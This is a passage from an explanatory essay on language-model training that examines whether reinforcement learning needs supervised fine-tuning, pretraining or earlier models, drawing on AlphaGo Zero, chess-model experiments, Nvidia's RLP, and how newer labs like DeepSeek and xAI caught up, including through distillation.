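RL without SFT has also failed, usually because the model almost never earned a reward and so had nothing to learn from. Suppose a task requires five unusual tokens in the right places, and the base model chooses each of them 1 per cent of the time. It will succeed about once in ten billion attempts, so a run as long as R1-Zero's would almost certainly contain no successes. If a little SFT raises each of those probabilities to 90 per cent, 59 per cent of attempts will succeed, giving RL many successes to learn from.

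*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (Noonan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of this kind. A model reads documents and writes down the facts as triples, such as (Lionel Messi, football club, Inter Miami). It then answers questions by looking up those facts using a special notation. When the researchers started RL directly from the base model, the reward collapsed and the model stopped looking facts up and answered from memory instead, despite a dedicated prompt and extra rewards for the right format. RL probably reinforced this habit, because answers from memory are sometimes right and therefore rewarded.

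SFT on 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problem. The model did not need all of that training. Versions taken from early in the SFT run started RL with lower scores but finished about level with versions that had more SFT. This recipe therefore needed SFT, but mainly to introduce the notation.

A better prompt can sometimes replace SFT. Noonan and colleagues compared their system with Search-R1, which searches ordinary text, and found that their version of Search-R1 also tended not to use its search tool. They addressed this by adding one worked example to the prompt, and after training, this version scored slightly higher on average than their own system. They expect larger base models with stronger prompts to depend less on SFT.

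*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of how to combine RL in several subjects, makes the broader claim that without SFT, RL for coding and for agents that use tools "can hardly proceed", because the base model can barely produce well-formed code or valid tool calls. The paper uses this claim to justify its design but reports no experiment that tested it. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, already scored 16.5 per cent on a set of programming problems and 29.7 per cent on a test of tool use. The claim may well hold for agents, since those scores may come mostly from easy items and the agent training required several correct calls in a row. It is doubtful for code, since R1-Zero solved half the problems on a version of the same programming test without SFT, though its base model was far larger.

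Cell-o1, a 2025 biology model, is another reported case in which RL needed SFT first. It matches each cell in a batch to its type, using data on which genes are active. Such tasks are hard to start learning by trial and error, because eight cells can be matched to eight types in 40,320 ways and only one is entirely right. Before RL, its developers trained it to imitate worked reasoning from a stronger model.

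When a model fails to learn from reinforcement learning without SFT, changing the problems or the reward sometimes fixes it. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Mistral 7B learned from easy problems, but on hard ones it earned almost no rewards and its responses grew longer without getting better. Llama 3.1 8B failed when they deducted a point for any answer that was not in a box, because the model often found the right answer but didn't box it correctly. It improved once they dropped the rule. An experimenter who had tried only the hard problems or the strict rule could easily have concluded that these models needed SFT.

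### A controlled experiment

Outsiders can rarely find out what was in a commercial model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models, with 100 million parameters each, from scratch on problems they had generated themselves. They kept the data for the different training steps separate.

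The problems were like those in a school textbook. For example, if a zoo has two elephants and three times as many lions, how many animals are there in total? Solving this takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Each problem had an underlying graph of which quantities depend on which others, so the researchers could set the exact number of operations and put the same calculation into a story about a zoo or a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. Their main measure was pass@128, which allows 128 attempts at each problem.

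Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of worked problems with two to ten operations. It could then solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range they call its "edge of competence", and almost none with 15 to 20. They then applied RL with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and tested the results.

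On problems with up to ten operations, RL made the model more reliable in a single attempt but did not improve pass@128, whichever problems it trained on, so the model was only making better use of what it could already do. On harder problems, training at the edge of the model's competence raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had hardly ever solved before and which were not in its RL training. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

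These results help reconcile two groups of researchers. One group tested mostly mathematics and coding tasks that pretraining covers well, found that a base model given enough attempts matches the same model after RL, and concluded that RL adds nothing new. The other group found large gains from RL on artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. On this account, both were right about their own tasks. The results also fit the theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which a model trained with RL learned long chains of steps only if the training included short ones.

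The practical advice is to train on problems the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and to choose new ones as it improves. This may take a model further without SFT than training on a fixed set of hard problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding rewards for correct intermediate steps improved single-attempt scores on the harder problems by 4 to 5 per cent.

**How much pretraining is enough.** In another experiment, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story. For a second kind, pretraining included only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied their share of the data. RL then used both kinds equally, at every level of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer to it during RL. With 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20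 operations in the second kind of story, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 per cent.

So RL could build long solutions only from simple pieces the model had already learned. The 1 per cent threshold may not apply to larger models, though, because the experiment does not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A frontier model may well have enough examples of a rare subject even if that subject makes up a tiny share of its data.

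**Mid-training against RL.** The last comparison concerned mid-training, which here meant more training on worked solutions, this time for problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare it with RL at equal cost, Zhang and colleagues converted RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N \, r \, L$$

N is the number of RL samples, r is the number of attempts at each (six), and L is the maximum length of each attempt (2,048 tokens). RL takes more compute per token than mid-training because the model must generate the text before training on it. By this formula, one RL sample takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

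They then divided a fixed budget between the two steps in five ways, from all mid-training to all RL. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best single-attempt scores. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the budget on RL after a short period of mid-training worked better. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on these hardest problems.

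RL alone still improved the model, so mid-training was useful here but not necessary. The comparison also somewhat favours mid-training, because it equalises compute but not the information the model receives. In mid-training, the model learns from complete solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, while in RL it gets feedback only on whether its own attempts were right. None of these models had a separate SFT step, but all of them had learned from worked solutions in pretraining, so the experiment cannot show what RL would do with a model that had never seen any.

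Evidence from larger models also suggests that mid-training makes RL more effective. Llama models usually gain less from RL than Qwen models, but Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama models did about as well as stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach with RL.

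R1-Zero may be a counterexample, depending on what counts as mid-training. DeepSeek ended its base model's pretraining with a "cooldown" phase, but says that all the data in that phase came from the web and that it did not deliberately add answers from OpenAI's models. If mid-training means separate training on instructions and worked reasoning, R1-Zero skipped it. However, the base model's ordinary pretraining data included plenty of worked reasoning, and nobody has shown that RL would succeed without any.

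### What open models do now

Developers generally still use SFT before RL, which R1-Zero skipped. *To Mix or To Merge* describes SFT followed by RL as standard practice for leading models, and cites DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. DeepSeek-V4 and Instella-MoE, both from 2026, also had SFT before RL, and Instella-MoE had mid-training too.

This is partly because a product has to do many things that a program cannot score, and partly because SFT is an efficient way to get most of the improvement on tasks that a program can score. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that SFT on about 14 million examples raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.7 to 56.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and that RL in mathematics then raised it to 77.7 per cent. This almost exactly matches R1-Zero's score, though the Qwen model has less than a hundredth as many parameters. A developer who can get such examples has little reason to skip SFT,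 even if RL could eventually work without it.

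## Can a model skip pretraining on human data?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, but its base model had already trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it probably written by people. In that first training stage, a model learns to imitate what people have written or done. Board-game programs have skipped this stage and become stronger than any human player.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

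In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts, then improved through RL in games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned Go without any human games. The imitation step had looked necessary at the time. The paper notes that two earlier programs that learned by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for several months and beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that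 version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

The score exaggerates what DeepMind gained by dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The team made a fairer comparison by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within the first day of training. However, the second network only imitated people, while AlphaGo was also trained with RL after imitation.

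AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and kept some hand-written features. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Because Master also used hand-written features, we can't tell whether the human games made it weaker. But AlphaGo Zero shows that a Go program can reach a superhuman level without human games.

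In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to three games, training a separate copy for each with almost identical settings. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Time taken | Final match of 100 games |
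|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

These times are short partly because 5,000 chips were generating games in parallel. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one.

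AlphaGo Zero started without human games or inherited weights, but its design drew on earlier work. Its network design came from image recognition and its search method from earlier Go programs. DeepMind had also learned from AlphaGo that networks and search work well together. It had retrained one part of AlphaGo several times on the program's own games, which Silver and Schrittwieser's team describe as a first step towards the new method.

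AlphaGo Zero also learned some skills in a different order from humans. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### Why self-play could start from random weights

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each point in a simulation, it picks the move a with the highest value of

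$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. After 1,600 simulations, the share of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own. Training then reduces the loss

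$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the actual result of the game. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 2 per cent, but the search keeps finding that it captures a large group and spends half its visits on it. The network's target for that move is then 50 per cent. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets.

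This works from random weights because the program has the rules built in. It can list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score a finished game. The network's estimates are useless at first, but near the end of a game some simulations reach a final position, where the rules determine the result. The network can learn to evaluate these late positions first and then the ones before them. The late positions are the easy examples that Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem requires.

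Self-play also supplies rewards from the first game. If two Go players move at random, one of them still wins. Random chess games usually end in a draw, but some end in checkmate. The opponent improves along with the program, so the program continues to win about half its games and always has both wins and losses to learn from.

Self-play can be much harder without search. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human games, and versions trained without human data were far weaker in DeepMind's tests. In StarCraft II, players see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a similarly complicated game, started from random weights and beat the world champions in 2019. But its engineers had used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for intermediate successes, such as collecting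 gold.

### Why language is different

A language model with random weights picks each token almost at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that it writes one particular ten-token answer is

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-47}$$

Even if a trillion different wordings were acceptable, the chance of success would be only about 10⁻³⁵ per attempt. A computer making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10²⁶, so RL would have no successful attempts to reinforce.

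A pretrained model doesn't have to be good at a task to escape this problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 0.06$$

In a batch of 1,000 such problems, about 62 would produce a success to learn from.

The difficulty comes from how few random strings of tokens earn a reward, almost none, as well as from the number of possible outputs. Go also has an astronomical number of possible games, but a player earns a reward in about half of its games against an equal opponent.

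Making the answers shorter helps less than it seems. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that could output only such numbers would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. But reinforcing these lucky guesses would teach the program to guess common answers rather than do mathematics. A pretrained model's rare successes are more useful because they often come from reasoning that also works on other problems.

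Text also contains information that a learner could not work out alone. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, so a program with enough computing power could discover everything useful in human games. No set of rules determines that the French word for "chair" is *chaise*, or when a battle took place. Two programs exchanging messages might develop a language, but they wouldn't learn French that way. A model that communicates with people has to get such facts from people, although it might need far less text than models use now.

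Search is also harder to use with language models. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried a search method like AlphaGo's but had little success using it to improve the model repeatedly. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning.

### How much pretraining does RL need?

Chess lets researchers study this question with small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess moves instead of words. The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from the chess site Lichess. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on lines of play generated by a pretrained model and arranged as a chain of thought. For RL,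 the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

The team compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in models with 20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters. The models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predicted human moves, was a very good guide to how many puzzles they could solve after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 in size at a low level of RL compute and 0.99 at a high one, with a lower loss going with a better score. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues summarise both effects in one formula:

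$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the single-attempt score, L_pt is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it rises with T.

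They also worked out how best to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Pretraining mattered more when the budget was small, because RL made little progress from a weak starting point. Once the model had a good start, extra pretraining helped less. The formula suggests that the best share for RL also rises with model size, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million.

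RL steadily raised the single-attempt score, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts. More pretraining often raised that share more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely even when their initial probability was below 5 per cent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text found the same link between pretraining loss and the score after RL.

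All of these runs included pretraining, so the study measures how much pretraining helps, not whether RL can work without it. The formula can't be extended to zero pretraining either, because g depends on the logarithm of T, which is undefined when T is zero.

AlphaZero had already mastered chess without human data, so these models depend on pretraining because of how they learn, not because of the game. A program gives AlphaZero a list of legal moves. The chess language models write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a random model would produce one particular move about once in 43 million attempts. They even have to learn which moves are legal from human games. They also get no reward for a partly correct puzzle solution, and no search corrects their moves during training.

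### New strategies from simple pieces

Pretraining does not have to include the complete skill. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language in which fixed rules replace short strings with single letters, or the reverse. For example, one rule turns "dff" into "b". They pretrained a small transformer on chains of these replacements. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and was rewarded only if that letter was correct.

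The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems were too long to fit. The pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model could solve many problems within 16 attempts that the pretrained model rarely solved in 1,024. It had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a". It had also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once.

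These shortcuts appeared in stages. RL first made the model better at the single steps. Combined steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps around 12,500. A researcher who stopped the run early would have concluded that RL only improves existing skills.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with a simpler method, which collects the model's successful answers and trains it to imitate them. That method improved faster at first but then levelled off, because some successful answers contained invalid steps and the model learned those too. RL also learns from failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Their account of group relative policy optimisation implies that the push towards that kind of step is proportional to

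$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G - n}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures, the shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. RL therefore discourages the shortcut, while imitating the successes would encourage it.

The new strategies still depended on pretraining. When the researchers changed the mix of steps in the pretraining data, they found that RL could build shortcuts only if pretraining had taught the model to string reductions together. Zhang, Neubig and Yue similarly found that RL needed at least a little earlier exposure to a kind of problem. But a program had generated all the pretraining data in the artificial language, so a model may need pretraining but not human data, at least where a program can produce the basic steps.

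### Can pretraining be a trap?

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining on text can make later learning worse. A model that learns to predict text may rely on superficial patterns, such as which words often occur together. RL then starts from those patterns and may settle into a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. The paper cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the precedent.

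To test this, they trained models to play Go on a small 9 × 9 board. One model started from random weights and learned only by RL. Others first learned to imitate games by top players, then trained by RL with a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained network. The RL-only model won 66 per cent of its games against a pretrained model with a mild penalty and 92 per cent against one with a stricter penalty.

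The experiment mainly shows the effect of the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of player could converge on the same best strategy with unlimited training and no penalty. They argue that language models need such a penalty because otherwise RL can teach them to earn rewards with gibberish. DeepSeek took a middle way with R1-Zero by regularly updating the reference copy. This let the model move far from its starting point without producing gibberish, though its reasoning was hard to read.

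Another of their tests gives the argument mixed support. They asked language models to write short programs in an obscure programming language with only eight commands. On the simplest task, printing two-letter words, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 64 to 71 per cent of the time, while the other models succeeded at most 13 per cent of the time. But o1 almost never sorted a list correctly. Han and colleagues take these results as evidence that text-trained models reason poorly in unfamiliar settings. However, o1 had both pretraining and extensive RL, so its lead suggests that RL can overcome at least some of the habits that pretraining creates. The tests also used models from early 2025, which later models have far surpassed.

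The usual reply to Han and colleagues is that exploration is impossible without human text. Shen and colleagues write that learning only from experience is "not yet practical" for language models, because a random model would be rewarded extremely rarely. They consider it more useful to ask how good the pretrained starting point has to be. Han and colleagues also consider RL from scratch infeasible in natural language, and propose starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols. With ten symbols, a random model produces a particular five-symbol answer once in 100,000 attempts on average, which is often enough to start learning. The model would then apply the reasoning skills it learned to language.

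That plan would postpone learning from human text rather than skip it, and it is still unknown whether the skills would carry over. Stern and colleagues found no lasting benefit from training on synthetic strings before text, but their models learned by prediction, not by RL.

### Moving RL into pretraining

A less radical option is to use RL on ordinary text before pretraining ends. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe a method from the chip maker Nvidia in which the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token. The reward for a thought c is

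$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next and x_{<t} is the text before it. The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Even a slightly useful thought earns something, so the model does not have to wait for a complete correct answer, and nobody has to write a program that checks answers.

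Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary pretraining on the same text. Generating thoughts takes a lot of compute, so they also compared the methods at equal compute. RLP on 170 million tokens then scored 43.4, and ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens scored 38.0.

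A 12-billion-parameter model averaged 61.3 with RLP and 42.8 with ordinary pretraining. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the two versions scored 68.1 and 65.3. Most of the early advantage therefore came from abilities that later training would have brought out anyway, but some of it lasted.

RLP changes when RL begins, but it doesn't remove pretraining. The larger model had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens before RLP, which used only 250 million. RLP also still depends on existing text, because its rewards come from predicting that text. A model with random weights would write meaningless thoughts that hardly affected its predictions, so it would probably learn very slowly from RLP.

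Other developers are adding more worked reasoning to the pretraining data. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as an example. The added reasoning makes pretraining more useful for RL, but it also makes the model depend more on reasoning written by people or other models.

### Betting on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has long wanted to do without human data. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that AI research had long aimed to "bypass this step" of relying on human data. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues argued that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that it may limit how good a system can become. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems in general should learn mainly by acting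 in an environment and observing the results.

Both have since started companies. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. The company aims to build superintelligence through RL. Four of the six people it recently added as cofounders came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google.

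Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes their goal as building agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they believe the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent must keep correcting its understanding of the world.

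If they are right about simulators, AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for their plan than it appears. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. At an hour per game, those games would take about 560 years. An agent that learns in the real world would have to learn from far fewer attempts or combine the experience of many copies.

Ineffable has attracted investors and experienced researchers, but neither is evidence that this approach works. Oak Lab's trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts is also only a goal. To show that a general system can skip human data, either company would have to train one from random weights until it has a skill that other systems learn from text, such as writing software, without using human text or the output of models trained on it.

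Formal mathematics would be a good place to try, because a computer can check every step of a proof, just as it can check every move in Go. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses AlphaZero's method, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it started from a pretrained language model.

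## Can a developer reach the frontier without building earlier models?

The stages here are whole earlier models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI built before GPT-4. A newcomer that had to repeat such a series would always be years behind, but at least three companies that started in 2023 came near the frontier within three years. They could skip most of the earlier models because others had already built them, though each company also built its own series.

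### Three latecomers

Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. According to xAI's *Our Mission*, the company finished training its first model, with 33 billion parameters, on 18 August. DeepSeek also started that July, as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot AI had started in Beijing in March. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the first GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

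| Model | Released | Age of the company | Score | OpenAI model of similar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 18 months | 139.3 | o3-mini, 141.0 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 months | 147.4 | o3, 146.8 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 32 months | 145.1 | GPT-5.1, 150.2 |

The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, so Grok 4 was level with o3. GPT-5 overtook both a month later. In August 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, was close to the lead again. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scores Grok 4.6 at 61 on the testing firm's own index, two points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6.

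How close the Chinese companies have come depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, while the tests in DeepSeek's own report suggested about two. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but 44 to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages.

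Eight months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI also rates models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar when it revised its index in October to put 60 per cent of the weight on tests that were private or had withheld answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12. Latecomers may do worse on private tests because they have copied the skills that public tests measure, or because they tuned their models to those tests, but we can't determine which from the scores alone.

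### What they inherited

xAI inherited mainly people. McBride (2023) reported that its first staff came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto, among other places. Fortune (2023) lists a founding member with more than six years at DeepMind and a cofounder from OpenAI, and xAI's own page counts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models its team had worked on. The company had not built GPT-4, but some of its engineers knew how to.

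That kind of knowledge saves a lot of work. In a 2025 video about GPT-4.5, an OpenAI employee estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4 from scratch using what the company had since learned, whereas the original had taken hundreds. Knowing that an approach works also helps, as it would have helped anyone trying to build GPT-2 in 2005.

DeepSeek relied more on published research. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) traces its methods to their origins. The transformer came from Google. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm simplifies one that OpenAI published in 2017. Other researchers had already split networks into "experts", only a few of which process each token, and DeepSeek split them more finely. DeepSeek also used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and trained on Nvidia chips. Moonshot in turn based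 Kimi K2's design on DeepSeek-V3's.

These methods saved a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, yet R1 scores 13 points higher. Epoch estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train Grok 4, 125 times as much as for R1.

None of this means that the companies went straight to their best models. Grok 4 followed Grok 1, 2 and 3. DeepSeek had tried one of V3's main components in DeepSeek-V2, a smaller model. As a transformer writes, it has to store some numbers for every earlier token, and in long conversations they fill the chip's memory. V2 stores a compressed version. If a model has n_h attention heads with d_h numbers each, in each of l layers, the formulas in Wang and Kantarcioglu's review imply a saving of

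$$\frac{2\,n_h d_h l}{\tfrac{9}{2}\,d_h l} = \frac{4\,n_h}{9}$$

DeepSeek-V2 has 128 attention heads, so its key-value cache is about 57 times smaller than that of an ordinary transformer with the same number of heads. DeepSeek could have waited to introduce this design in V3, but it would have risked a model almost three times the size without testing the design first.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

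Latecomers can also train their models on the outputs of earlier ones, which is called distillation. In April 2026, a lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. TechRound, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (carried by AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers because they pay for an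 expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

DeepSeek measured what a stronger teacher is worth. In the preprint on R1, it reports two experiments on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. In one, it applied reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, as it had with R1-Zero. In the other, it used only supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples that it had put together while training R1. These are the percentages of problems each model solved in a single attempt:

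| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test and cost DeepSeek far less, excluding the cost of training R1, the teacher model. The comparison therefore measures what a developer gains by starting with a teacher that has already been trained.

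It also doesn't show that a model of this size needs a teacher. Two months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University improved the reinforcement learning and reached 50 per cent on AIME with the same base model and half as many steps. That is still far below 72.6, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B, also from March 2025 and built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 79.5 after extensive reinforcement learning. QwQ may have had a teacher too, because Alibaba started from a version that had already had some other training and did not say where the examples used in that training came from.

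Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a better comparison of compute. It tests two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a larger model's answers and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours. Further distillation from a larger model, this time using the small model's own answers, raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute.

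One might expect a student to remain below its teacher, in which case distillation could never take anyone past the frontier. But a developer can throw away the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 30 per cent of the time. If it makes eight attempts at each and a program keeps the correct ones, the chance of getting at least one correct solution to a given problem is

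$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

The student can then train on correct solutions to 94 per cent of the problems, although its teacher solves only 30 per cent in one attempt. This method requires a way to check answers, so it works better for mathematics than for essays.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's experiment makes the official's view plausible for reasoning in small models, where a teacher model made a large difference. The view is less plausible for pretraining, where DeepSeek's savings came mostly from model design and efficient use of chips.

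### Other ways that models help build models

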